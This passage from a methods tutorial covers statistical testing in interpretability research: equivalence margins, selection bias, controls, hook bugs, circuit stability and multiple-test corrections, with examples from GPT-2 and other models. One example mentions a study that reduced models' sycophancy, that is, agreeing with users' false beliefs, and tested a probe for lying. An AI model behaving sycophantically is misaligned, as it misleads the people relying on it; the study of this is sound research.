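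Readers may disagree about the right margin, so a researcher can report the result at more than one. Ternovtsii and Bilak found that five of their ten pairs of router variants were equivalent at a margin of 0.02, and all ten at 0.03 and 0.05. The claim that all ten pairs are equivalent therefore depends on accepting a margin of 0.03. The researcher should still name one main margin in advance, so that they can't pick whichever gives the best result afterwards.

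### The smallest margin the data support

Instead of choosing a margin, a researcher can report the smallest one at which TOST would pass. This is the distance from zero to the further end of the 90% interval:

smallest margin = |mean difference| + t × SE

where t is 1.83 for ten pairs. In the running example it is 0.063 + 1.83 × 0.047, or 0.148 logits before rounding, which corresponds to a change of about 16% in the odds. For the pooled content effect in MambaVision-T it is 0.044 points.

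*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* uses this approach. Its AUROC measures how well a model's reports separate real changes to its computation from sham ones, with 50% meaning guessing. The models beat guessing by about 0.07 percentage points, and the smallest supported margin was 0.15 points. The paper argues that this approach takes the choice of margin away from the researcher. The choice then falls to the reader, who has to decide whether 0.15 points is negligible, though nearly everyone would agree that it is in this case.

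In other cases the bound is too wide to be reassuring. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, studied what happens when a new version of a language model takes over scoring research proposals. The smallest margin was 0.143 standard deviations for one null result and 0.427 for another, which came from a replication with only 33 proposals. They say the replication result should be read as inconclusive, and they call both figures "exclusion bounds" rather than declarations of equivalence.

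Every data set, even one that shows a clear difference, has a smallest margin that it supports. Zhang and Yang list an effect of 0.214 whose 95% interval excludes zero, and its smallest supported margin is 0.344. A researcher who looks at that margin and then sets their own just above it will always find a match. The 5% limit on false matches holds only if the margin is chosen independently of the data.

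The bound itself is valid. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, the true difference would exceed the bound in at most 5% of cases. In the running example, a researcher can therefore write that the data rule out an average change of 0.148 logits or more. A reader who had already settled on a margin of 0.25 can accept that as a match. But the researcher shouldn't write that the networks are "equivalent within 0.15", because that implies someone judged 0.15 negligible before seeing the result.

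### Why single matches do not add up

A network that matches the original when each of six components is ablated separately may not match it when all six are ablated together. If the effects add, six changes of just under 0.10 logits could total nearly 0.60, and the combined effect is often larger than the sum.

Kousar and Zia removed all the blocks of one type together. In MambaVision-T, removing the six Mamba blocks one at a time caused drops that sum to 1.06 points, while removing them together caused a drop of 3.90 points. For the six attention blocks, the single drops sum to 2.96 points and the joint drop was 20.58, although five of the single drops were below 0.6 points. Across the three model sizes, the joint drop was 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the single drops.

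Two large perturbations might compound regardless of their content, so joint removal also needs a matched control. Real ablations of several blocks may push the residual stream in similar directions, and separate shuffles would destroy that alignment, so Kousar and Zia also applied the same shuffle to every block in a stage. The performance drop from these controls was 1.4 to 2.5 times the sum of their single effects, so part of the compounding is generic. But in T, actually removing the attention blocks together lowered performance by 12.8 points more than the aligned control did, which shows that their content was very important jointly even though it had almost no visible effect in single ablations.

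Results differed for pairs of blocks. In three of the four attention pairs that compounded most, aligned shuffles reproduced nearly all of the extra damage. Only the pair L2B4 and L2B5 did clearly more harm than its control, by 0.84 points. Without the aligned control, all four pairs would have looked like evidence of shared content.

Compensation probably explains the group result. If several blocks carry overlapping information, the others can supply it when one is removed, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small did when Wang and colleagues ablated the Name Movers. The experiment does not show whether the remaining blocks change their behaviour or were carrying the information all along. Either way, a match after one ablation holds only while the other components are in place.

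An ablation may also fail to remove the information. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) tested a common method in which researchers train a probe (a simple classifier that reads some quantity from a layer's activations), delete the direction the probe uses, and check whether the model still performs its task. In one case, a new probe trained on the altered activations was 98.8% accurate, compared with 98.7% before the deletion, because the layer also encoded the quantity in other directions.

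When Jiang instead deleted directions one after another until no linear probe could beat chance, two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their relative accuracy. Deleting the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3%. In one of the models, deleting only the first direction lowered accuracy on a task by 0.02%, which would pass an equivalence test at almost any margin. A researcher should train a new probe to check that the information is gone before treating such a match as evidence that the model does not need it.

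## Five attention heads in GPT-2: selecting and testing on separate data

The tests so far assume that the researcher chose a component or circuit before seeing the scores used to test it. In practice, researchers often ablate many components and test only the ones that look interesting. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, ablated all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, but used one set of prompts to pick heads and another to test them.

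Each prompt listed four common words and then repeated the first three, as in "river table green horse. river table green", so the right continuation was "horse". Huang generated 200 prompts and, before measuring any effects, put 100 in a discovery set and 100 in a held-out set. The effect of a head was the average fall in the log-probability of the right word when Huang replaced that head's output with zero:

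effect = mean log p(right word), original − mean log p(right word), ablated

Effects are measured in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms. A positive effect means damage, so its sign is the opposite of the paired difference used elsewhere.

Of the five heads with the largest effects on the discovery prompts, three were in the first layer, one in the second and one in the last. On the held-out prompts, their effects averaged 0.412 nats, with a 95% interval from 0.353 to 0.474. A fall of 0.412 nats reduces the probability of the right word by about a third. Each head was ablated separately, so the average does not measure the effect of removing all five together.

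### Why the best of many looks better than it is

A component's measured effect is its true effect plus chance error from the choice of prompts, so the component that looks most or least important usually ranks there partly by chance. If none of the 144 heads mattered, the top five would still average about 2.2 standard errors above zero on the prompts used to choose them. An ordinary p-value from those prompts is invalid because it assumes that the researcher chose the heads without looking at their scores.

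Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated 100 candidates with no true effect and computed a 90% confidence interval for the highest-scoring one. The interval contained the true value, zero, in only 0.85% of 2,000 simulations. It contains zero only if all 100 estimates are less than 1.645 standard errors above zero, which has a probability of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

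The same thing happens when researchers look for a circuit that matches the original. Suppose several circuits lower the average logit difference by exactly 0.10, so none matches the original at a margin of 0.10. A researcher tests each circuit on 40 prompts and reports the one with the smallest measured drop. If the paired differences vary as much as in the running example, the standard error of each measured drop is 0.023.

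| Circuits tried | Expected loss of the best one | Chance that at least one passes TOST | Chance that the chosen one passes on 40 new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 5% | 5% |
| 20 | 0.057 | 64% | 5% |
| 100 | 0.042 | 99.4% | 5% |

With 20 circuits, the one that scores best typically seems to lose about half as much as it really does, and TOST will probably declare a match. The table assumes that the chance errors in the circuits' scores are independent. When circuits share many components, or the researcher tests them on the same prompts, their errors tend to go in the same direction, so picking the best one usually understates the loss by less than the table shows.

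Testing on new prompts solves the problem because they are independent of the luck that decided the choice. Neufeld and colleagues point out that the researcher can choose as informally as they like, provided the second set plays no part in the choice. Testing on half the prompts is less precise, making the standard error about 1.4 times as large. Neufeld and colleagues also review methods that use all the data and adjust for the selection, but these can give extremely wide intervals when the winner only just beats the runner-up. If the prompts are synthetic, generating more is usually easier. A researcher could also correct for the number of circuits tried, but would need to know that number.

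Luck probably had little influence in Huang's experiment. The 144 heads ranked almost the same on both sets of prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.974. Neufeld and colleagues likewise found that when one candidate was far ahead of the others, the ordinary 90% interval contained the true value 88.8% of the time. But Huang had to measure the ranking on a second set to know it was stable.

Both of Huang's sets came from the same generator, so the result may not hold for other kinds of copying. Huang also tried only one split. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), which searched 1,089 locations in a language model for information about demographic identity, has stricter checks. One selects locations on three templates and scores them on a fourth, and another repeats a random half-and-half split 200 times. A held-out set also stops being held out once it influences a choice, such as when a circuit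 fails and the researcher tries another on the same prompts.

### Comparison with other heads

Huang compared the five selected heads with 1,000 random sets of five heads from anywhere in the network. A second control used 1,000 sets with the same number of heads from each layer as the selected set, but none of the selected heads. Matching by layer matters because ablating heads in some layers may do more damage regardless of what those heads compute. Huang repeated the experiment on DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2 with six layers. The table gives effects in nats, with the range of the middle 90% of control sets in brackets.

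| | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selected heads, held-out effect | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Random heads | 0.029 (−0.033 to 0.113) | 0.080 (−0.026 to 0.231) |
| Layer-matched heads | 0.051 (0.001 to 0.098) | 0.054 (−0.017 to 0.128) |
| Selected heads, copying effect minus arithmetic effect | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| Random heads, copying effect minus arithmetic effect | 0.011 (−0.130 to 0.163) | 0.023 (−0.159 to 0.222) |

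In GPT-2 small, none of the 1,000 sets of either kind did as much damage as the selected heads, so p = 1/1,001, or about 0.001. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the test is easy to pass, because the top five of 144 heads will do more damage than random sets whenever some heads consistently matter more than others, whatever those heads do.

The controls are also useful to someone looking for a match. According to Huang's averages, the 139 heads outside the top five had a mean effect of about 0.015 nats, which lowers the probability of the right word by 1.5%. A researcher should therefore expect a near-match after ablating an arbitrary head, and learns little about a particular head from finding one.

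Other studies match their controls more closely. *ObserverBench* (2026) ranked 784 heads by where they directed their attention, ablated the top 32 on one set of prompts, and kept the eight whose effects had a high enough lower confidence bound. It then compared these eight with control heads on 256 new prompts. Each control came from the same layer as the head it was matched to and had similar attention and output size, but the matching did not use the controls' ablation effects. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) also ablates every head in the chosen layers, which gives an upper limit for the damage.

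### Are the heads specific to copying?

Heads that matter for copying might matter for every task, so Huang also measured the effect of ablating the same heads on simple addition problems and subtracted it from the effect on copying. The difference in GPT-2 small was 0.139 nats, which means that ablating the five heads also did about 0.27 nats of damage on arithmetic. Random sets of heads matched or exceeded 0.139 nats often enough to give p = 0.078.

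Huang committed to one larger run, with 500 prompts per task, and to reporting the result whatever it was, rather than adding prompts until the p-value crossed 0.05, which is tempting when a result is this close. Ablating the heads still damaged copying far more than ablating the controls did (p = 0.001), but the specificity estimate fell to 0.056 nats and its p-value rose to 0.274. In DistilGPT2, by contrast, the selected heads were clearly more important for copying than for arithmetic (p = 0.001).

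Huang concludes that the larger run is evidence against stable task specificity in GPT-2. The run does weaken the case for specificity, but 0.274 comes from a difference test, so it does not show that the heads matter equally for both tasks. More prompts would help only up to a point, because much of the spread among the random sets probably comes from real differences between heads, which more prompts would not reduce. Arithmetic is also an awkward comparison because GPT-2 small typically gives the right answer a probability of about 0.06%. A loss of 0.27 nats there may not be comparable to the same loss on a task the model can do.

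*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) also found that beating controls is not enough to support a claim. It studied sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations down into many features. Researchers often label a feature with the token that appears unusually often when the feature is active. All 16 deliberately meaningless features failed this labelling test. But when the experimenters ablated features that had passed, using separate data, only 45% affected their labelled token more than other tokens. The figure for matched controls was 0.5%, so the labels did carry information.

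### Comparison with a randomised network

Comparing the selected heads with random heads shows whether they stand out within this network. The randomised-network check from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* would show whether the same procedure finds equally impressive heads in a network that has learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond.

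As an example, the paper describes training linear probes to read the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences from each layer of the language model BERT. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer. But at no layer did they do significantly better than probes trained the same way on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Much of the sentiment information is in the words themselves and survives a pass through random layers.

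Applying this baseline to Huang's experiment would mean randomising GPT-2's weights, ranking all 144 heads again, selecting the top five and measuring their effect, then repeating this perhaps 100 times. Each random network goes through the same selection and benefits from the same kind of luck, so the comparison is fair even without held-out prompts. Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05.

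This baseline is especially useful for checking a claimed match. A network with random weights cannot do the task, so ablating most of it may barely change the score. If circuits in random networks match their own networks as closely as the proposed circuit matches the trained one, the match is not evidence of what the trained network learned.

Which weights to randomise depends on the question. Randomising all of them tests whether training mattered. The paper tested how well a model encodes the locations of places, and it kept the learned word embeddings and randomised only the later blocks. Those networks still recovered much of the geography, but the trained model's final layers did clearly better. A comparison with fully random networks could not have separated what the blocks had learned from what the embeddings already contained.

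### Scores that have no room to change

GPT-2 small answered none of Huang's 200 arithmetic problems correctly, so no ablation could lower its score. If a researcher disabled every head and the network still got everything wrong, all the paired differences in accuracy would be zero, and the two networks would count as matching under TOST at any margin.

The problem remains when accuracy is slightly above zero. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026), an ablation lowered a model's accuracy on a synthetic task from 1% to 0.25%. The model lost three quarters of its correct answers, but its accuracy fell by only 0.75 percentage points. With a margin of 2 points, no loss could count as a mismatch, because accuracy could fall by at most 1 point.

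A score near 100% causes a different problem, because the probability of the right word can fall with little change in accuracy. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying prompts right, but its mean log-probability for the right word was −0.83 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 44%. An ablation that lowered this to 29% could still leave the right word in first place on nearly every prompt.

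*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends continuous scores for exploratory work for this reason, though it accepts accuracy for confirming a result when the claim is about getting answers right. Huang used log-probability throughout. Log-probability has no lower bound, but it can change very little when the probability is already close to 1. With two possible answers, reducing the correct answer's lead from 10 logits to 8 lowers its log-probability by only 0.0003 nats, while the logit difference falls by 2.

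*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* uses the logit of the correct token as its main score. In one ablation, this score moved by 52.5 standard deviations and the loss by only 1.95. The loss may have failed to reflect a real change, but a raw logit can also exaggerate a change, because if every logit falls by the same amount, the probabilities stay the same. Subtracting a competing token's logit cancels any shift that all the logits share.

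### A hook in the wrong place

Researchers usually ablate a head with a hook, a piece of code that changes values while the network runs. Each of the 12 heads in a layer of GPT-2 small produces 64 numbers. The attention block joins these into a list of 768, multiplies it by the output projection matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream. To ablate one head, the hook must set that head's 64 numbers to zero before the multiplication.

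Huang found existing code that set 64 numbers to zero after the projection matrix, which had already mixed all the heads together. Suppose there are only two heads, with outputs a and b, and the projection turns them into a + b and a − b. The correct way to remove the first head is to set a to zero before the projection, which gives b and −b. Setting the first number to zero after the projection gives 0 and a − b, which still contains both heads.

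The two versions gave almost unrelated results. Across the 144 heads, the correlation between the heads' effects in the two versions was 0.057, and no head appeared in both top-five lists. In DistilGPT2, the correlation was 0.001.

No test on the resulting scores would reveal this mistake, because the misplaced hook does change the network. The changes can be large, and they could replicate on held-out prompts and exceed those from random controls made with the same hook. A hook that never runs is worse for equivalence testing, because the "ablated" network is then an exact copy of the original and passes the test at any margin.

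The remedy is to test the code, as Huang does by checking that the hook sets the intended numbers to zero, that it leaves the others unchanged, and that removing it restores the original output. Running an ablation that should cause a mismatch, like Ternovtsii and Bilak's control, would also expose a hook that does nothing.

### How much a circuit depends on the sample

Huang's ranking of single heads was stable, but automated searches for whole circuits often are not. Méloux and colleagues studied EAP-IG, a method that uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters and keeps the highest-scoring ones. They created 100 resampled versions of each data set by drawing prompts with replacement, searched for a circuit in each, and compared the circuits by their Jaccard index:

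J = connections in both circuits / connections in either circuit

It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with nothing in common. The averages were:

| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Greater-than | not listed | 0.42 | 0.33 |

An index of 0.67 means that two circuits of 20 connections share 16. At 0.33, two circuits of 16 connections share eight. The perfect score is less impressive because the circuit found for that task had only one connection. Méloux and colleagues report an overall average of 0.561, which falls to 0.50 without that case. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, and none of the other seven cases reaches it.

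Some of this variation comes from the search method. In GPT-2 small, gradient-based estimates of a connection's effect vary more between prompts, relative to their mean, than the exact effects do, and their standard deviation often exceeds the mean. Wu and colleagues developed a more principled way of scoring connections, and its circuits overlapped between samples at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more. The kind of resampling also matters. When Méloux and colleagues generated new data sets instead of resampling one, the average index rose to 0.79. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, the circuit and the model disagreed on 15% of prompts, down from 66%. Such a large gap suggests that the two experiments differed in more than random sampling.

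A test that takes one circuit as given, such as Shi and colleagues' sign test, does not account for this variation. Its error rate applies to testing the same circuit on new prompts, not to repeating the search. Passing the test on held-out prompts can therefore support the claim that this circuit matches the model, but not that it is *the* circuit for the task.

Very different circuits can match a model about equally well. For the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two settings of the same search method produced circuits with 10 and 28 connections. The circuits had only three connections in common, and they disagreed with the model on 20% and 19% of prompts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows why this happens with a network that copies its input along two paths and outputs 1 if either copy is 1. Either path alone reproduces the output perfectly, as do both together,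 so comparing outputs cannot distinguish these three circuits. Forcing one path to 1 when the input is 0 rules out the circuit without that path, because the full network's output changes and that circuit predicts no change.

It is less clear whether different circuits usually perform the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted copying circuits that gave equivalent outputs with an overlap as low as 0.37. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the analytic choices behind a circuit search on one task in GPT-2 small and found that the circuits differed in function as well as structure, although their structures were still more consistent than those of random circuits of the same size.

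Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running the search at least three times and keeping the connections that appear in a majority of runs. The resulting circuit is more stable, but it is new, so it needs its own test on prompts that none of the searches used. A researcher making a claim about the search method should instead test the circuit from each run on those prompts and report how many match the original network.

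## Twelve head sets and seventy-five circuits: correcting for many tests

Fresh prompts remove the bias from choosing a component by its score, but a researcher who tests many components will still get some wrong by chance. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019), Michel, Levy and Neubig picked the best attention head in each layer using separate data, then disabled all the other heads in that layer, one layer at a time. Their translation model has six layers for each of three kinds of attention, which makes 18 tests. At least eight of the 18 changes in translation quality were significant at p < 0.01. In BERT, none of the 12 changes was, although accuracy fell by as much as 0.96 percentage points.

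The tables do not indicate any correction for the number of tests. If disabling the heads never had any effect, 18 independent tests at the 1% level would still give at least one significant result about 17% of the time, but chance cannot account for the eight significant results. A correction would have made the threshold stricter, so fewer losses would have counted as significant and more layers would have seemed to need only one head.

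### Which error a correction prevents

Any correction for multiple tests makes it harder to reject a null hypothesis. The null hypothesis of a difference test is that the circuit matches the model, so correction makes circuits look more like the model. Correction guards against false matches in equivalence tests, where the null hypothesis is that the two don't match.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. If Shi and colleagues used 50 prompts, the IOI circuit failed their sign test with a p-value of 0.013. Correcting for the four circuits from trained models would raise this to 0.053, so the circuit would pass. Their minimality test does include a Bonferroni correction, so the more edges a circuit has, the harder it is to show that any one of them is useless.

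Viespoli and Nanni applied a Holm correction to their 48 difference tests on pruned vision models, but ran the equivalence tests at an uncorrected 5% level. The correction reduces the risk of falsely reporting that pruning changed a network, but not the risk of falsely reporting a match. After the correction, the probable damage in the ViT-Base model with eight blocks removed was not statistically significant, so that model counted as "inconclusive".

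The chance of a false match grows quickly with the number of circuits tested. In the previous section's example, 20 circuits exactly at the margin, tested independently, had a 64% chance of producing at least one false match. This is the worst case, because circuits well outside the margin hardly ever pass. A Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of 0.0025 or less for each circuit, which lowers the chance of any false match to just under 5%.

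Correcting for 20 circuits raises the multiplier in the TOST sample-size formula from 8.56 to about 16.7, so a perfect match needs roughly twice as many prompts to keep an 80% chance of passing. With 100 circuits, it needs about two and a half times as many as an uncorrected test.

A claim that *all* the circuits match needs no correction because every test has to succeed, as with the two tests in TOST. For example, in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) trained two models to be less sycophantic, meaning less likely to agree with a user's false beliefs, and checked whether a probe for sycophancy could still detect lying as well as before. The probe's score changed by less than 0.026 in both models, inside a margin of 0.05 set in advance. Because the claim covers both models, each can be tested at the 5% level. But Pandey supports the claim by noting that the 95% intervals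 before and after training overlap, whereas an equivalence test requires the interval for the *change* to fit inside the margin.

### Four corrections

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive among all the tests. For k independent tests of true null hypotheses at level α, it is

1 − (1 − α)ᵏ ≈ kα

for small α, which Wainer uses to derive the Bonferroni correction: to keep the rate at 5%, run each test at 0.05/k. Without a correction, 100 tests have a family-wise error rate of 99.4%. Wainer lists independence among the correction's assumptions, but the correction doesn't need it, because the chance of at least one error can never exceed the sum of the separate chances.

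The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the results declared positive. Limiting it is a weaker guarantee, since a researcher who accepts 40 circuits can expect up to two false matches at a rate of 5%. The four standard procedures are:

- Bonferroni compares every p-value with α/k.
- Holm sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with α/k, the next with α/(k − 1), and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. Like Bonferroni, it limits the family-wise error rate.
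- Benjamini–Hochberg compares the i-th smallest p-value with iα/k. It finds the largest i that meets its threshold and accepts that result and all the smaller p-values, including any that missed their own thresholds. It limits the false discovery rate if the tests are independent or positively dependent.
- Benjamini–Yekutieli does the same after dividing every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, and it limits the false discovery rate under any kind of dependence.

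Suppose a researcher runs equivalence tests on five circuits and gets p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.20. The table shows the threshold for each p-value.

| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg | Benjamini–Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.0044 |
| 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 | 0.0088 |
| 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 | 0.0131 |
| 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.0175 |
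| 0.20 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.0219 |
| Circuits accepted | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Holm gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and accepts every circuit that Bonferroni accepts, and sometimes more, so the only reason to prefer Bonferroni is simplicity. Here, Benjamini–Hochberg accepts the same four circuits that pass without correction. It suits a first screening, when the researcher will check the accepted circuits again. Holm is the better choice for certifying a circuit that other people will rely on.

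Benjamini–Yekutieli can be less powerful than Bonferroni, although Wainer writes that all the alternatives are more powerful. For example, a p-value of 0.008 beside four large ones is significant under Bonferroni, whose threshold is 0.010, but not under Benjamini–Yekutieli, whose threshold is 0.0044.

The number of tests, k, depends on the question. Comparing 12 ablated networks with the original takes 12 tests, whereas comparing all 13 networks with one another takes 78. The count also has to include any circuits that the researcher tested but left out of the write-up. Gardner and Brooks (2018), in *Evaluating Predictive Models of Student Success*, surveyed 87 modelling experiments on online courses and found none that corrected for multiple tests. One experiment had compared at least 1,400 models and another more than 10,000. In 20 of the 87, the researchers did not report how they tuned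 their models' settings, so readers could not count the comparisons.

### Twelve head sets and too few controls

A correction can also require a smaller p-value than the experiment can produce. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, had this problem with Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. Researchers often look for its "visual" heads by ranking heads by how much they attend to the relevant part of a picture. Kadir and Sonntag varied the ranking by using two kinds of question, two image collections, and three places to read the attention from (the last token of the prompt, the tokens of the question, or the tokens of the answer). This gave 12 sets of 100 heads.

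The test for whether the model needs a set of heads stopped those heads from attending to the image and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. The set's score was this fall minus the fall on images that did not show the answer. Each set had 20 controls, which were random sets with the same number of heads in every layer. The p-value is (b + 1)/(R + 1), as in the randomised-network check, where R is the number of controls and b is the number that score at least as high as the real set.

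With 20 controls, a p-value cannot fall below 1/21, or 0.048. Holm's procedure for 12 tests begins by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/12, or 0.0042. So even if all 12 sets had beaten all of their controls, none could have passed. Reaching that threshold requires at least 239 controls.

Seven of the 12 sets beat all 20 controls. Kadir and Sonntag reran the two strongest with 250 controls each. Masking these sets lowered the score by 0.116 and 0.126, which is 17 to 19 standard deviations more than the average control, and no control lowered it as much. Each set therefore has p = 1/251, or 0.048 after Holm correction. If a single control had matched either set, that set would not have been significant. Rerunning only the most promising sets was legitimate because the correction still counted all 12. The two results are hardly separate findings, however, because the sets share 85 of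 their 100 heads.

The other five sets that beat their 20 controls remain undecided, so it would be wrong to list them as sets the model can do without. With the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, 34 controls per set would have been enough for all seven to reach significance, if each still beat every one.

In a second experiment, Kadir and Sonntag hid one of the four pictures in a grid from the heads and used 100 controls per set, so the smallest possible p-value was about 0.0099. Ten of the 12 sets reached it. Holm would multiply this value by 12 and accept none of them, while Benjamini–Hochberg would accept all ten. But two of the ten had estimated effects of only 0.001 and 0.004, on a scale where the maximum was 0.716. When controls hardly vary, a set with a trivial effect can easily beat them, and neither correction filters out such effects.

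One way to avoid the problem is to run fewer tests. Kadir and Sonntag also compared all the sets found from the question's tokens with all those found from the last token. This single comparison gave a difference of 0.083 with p = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, though it gives less information about any one set.

The same arithmetic applies whenever a p-value is computed from random draws. Two earlier studies of visual heads each used one random set, which can't give a p-value below 0.5. With 100 random networks, the randomised-network check from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* can give a significant result after a Bonferroni correction for at most five tests. A signed-rank equivalence test on ten prompts has a smallest possible p-value of 1/1,024, so its limit is 51 tests. Researchers should therefore divide 0.05 by the number of tests before the experiment and check that the design can produce a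 p-value that small.

### Seventy-five circuits that ought to be the same

Bayat Makou and colleagues faced the opposite situation with their 75 copying circuits, because their main conclusion is that the circuits do not differ in what they compute. They ran three searches for each of five conditions in each of five Pythia language models. Four conditions each used words from one frequency band, from rarer to more common, and the fifth mixed the bands. The circuits' edges differed between bands, which might have meant that the models copy rare and common words in different ways.

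They tested for differences with several rank-based methods, including signed-rank tests and Kruskal–Wallis tests, which compare more than two groups, and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction at 0.05. For most of these tests, a significant result would be evidence against the circuits working alike. The correction leaves fewer significant results, so it makes it easier to conclude that they do work alike. For example, circuit size did not vary significantly between conditions after correction (all adjusted p-values were at least 0.064), yet in all four of the larger models, the circuits for rare words were larger than those for common words.

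The number of searches also limits these tests. For accuracy in the smallest model, the Kruskal–Wallis statistic was 13.5, the largest value possible with five groups of three, because the conditions' results did not overlap. The usual approximation gives p = 0.009, and the reported adjusted value was 0.036. Counting every possible arrangement of the ranks gives an exact p-value of about 7 × 10⁻⁷. Adjusting that value to 0.036 would take about 50,000 tests, so the analysis must have used the approximation. With exact p-values, some of the near misses might have become significant.

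Bayat Makou and colleagues deal with this better than most by reporting how small an effect they could have found. Their transfer test adds the edges found for only one band to the edges that all conditions share, then compares the gain in accuracy on that band with the gain on the others. The test has 80% power only if the advantage on the original band is at least 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model, on a scale where 1 is perfect accuracy, so it could easily miss a smaller advantage. When they ran their method on small transformers trained to use two different mechanisms, it did find the difference.

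With resample ablation, the advantage was 0.016 to 0.029 points and significant in every model. The edges "for" one band still helped the other bands 81% to 97% as much as their own. With zero ablation the advantage was at most 0.012 points, and with mean ablation it was not significant in any model. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes from the resampling. That is plausible, but zero ablation left the larger models close to chance, where there is little room for an advantage, and a non-significant result is not evidence that the effect is zero.

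An equivalence test, such as two one-sided tests (TOST), would test the conclusion directly. If the power figures refer to an ordinary two-sided test, the standard errors are between 0.005 and 0.009. TOST would then have 80% power at a margin of 0.027 for the model with the least precise estimate, if the true advantage were zero. A Bonferroni correction for five models would raise that margin to about 0.034. Passing the test would show that a circuit has no important advantage on its own band, but it would not show that the circuit matches the full model.

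Each of the 75 circuits also beat 100 random circuits with the same number of edges. Each result would have a p-value of 0.0099, so all 75 would be significant under the Benjamini–Hochberg correction but none under Holm's. Significance under Holm's correction would require at least 1,499 random circuits for each candidate.

### Nested circuits: testing in a fixed order

Many searches rank edges by importance and produce a series of circuits, each contained in the one before. A researcher usually wants the smallest that still matches. Fixed-sequence testing handles this without making any single test stricter:

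1. Rank the edges and fix the list of circuits on one set of prompts.
2. On new prompts, run an equivalence test on the largest circuit at the full 5% level.
3. If it passes, test the next largest, also at 5%.
4. Stop at the first failure and accept only the circuits that passed before it.

The family-wise error rate is at most 5% however many circuits are on the list. The largest circuit that does not truly match is the first one the procedure could wrongly accept, since every larger circuit does match. The chance of accepting it is at most 5%, and the procedure can accept a smaller, non-matching circuit only after accepting this one. Because any false match requires this one test to go wrong, the 5% limit holds however the tests are correlated.

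Suppose the five p-values from the table belong to nested circuits in order of size, with 0.004 for the largest. The procedure accepts four of them, while Holm accepts only two with the same guarantee. If the largest circuit had a p-value of 0.20 instead, the procedure would accept none. The order must not depend on the test data, because sorting the circuits by p-value and then testing them in sequence would be the same as not correcting at all.

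A larger circuit can match the original less closely than a smaller one. In GPT-2 small, adding the Negative Name Movers to a circuit lowers its score, and a circuit can also have a larger logit difference than the original. If a large circuit fails for such a reason, testing stops before it reaches a smaller circuit that matches. This reduces power but doesn't create false matches.

A binary search is faster but doesn't guarantee that the chance of a false match stays at or below 5%. It starts in the middle of the list and moves to a larger circuit after each failure. That circuit may also be a mismatch, with another 5% chance of passing. Searching about 1,000 sizes takes ten tests, so the chance of a false match could reach 40% if the tests were independent.

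### Circuits tested on the same prompts

The 64% for 20 circuits assumed independent tests, but shared components and prompts tend to push the circuits' errors in the same direction. For 20 circuits at the margin with equally correlated errors, the chance of at least one false match in a large sample is:

| Correlation between circuits' errors | At least one false match |
|---|---|
| 0 | 64% |
| 0.5 | about 34% |
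| 0.9 | about 14% |

Bonferroni and Holm remain valid at any correlation between tests, but they are stricter than necessary when the correlation is high. Benjamini–Hochberg also works well with the positive dependence that shared prompts normally create. Negative dependence is possible too, because ablating a head that supports the right answer and ablating one that opposes it can shift the same prompt's score in opposite directions. Benjamini–Yekutieli remains valid under negative dependence, but for 10,000 tests it divides every Benjamini–Hochberg threshold by almost 10.

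The sign-flipping permutation test can account for the actual correlation between circuits. For each prompt, the researcher applies the same random flip to every circuit, which preserves that correlation. After each set of flips, the researcher computes every circuit's test statistic and records only the largest. A circuit's adjusted p-value is the share of these maxima that are at least as large as its statistic on the unflipped data. To test equivalence, the researcher shifts the data as usual and runs the procedure once at each end of the margin, with a 2.5% error rate for each because some circuits may be too weak and others too strong.

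This method also solves the problem of too few controls. Kadir and Sonntag could have taken one random head set for each of the 12 rankings, recorded the highest score, and repeated this 20 times. A real set that beat all 20 maxima would have an adjusted p-value of 1/21, or 0.048, with no further multiplication. The random sets all scored close to zero, so the two strongest sets would almost certainly have passed with the controls from the first run.

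### When nearly everything is significant

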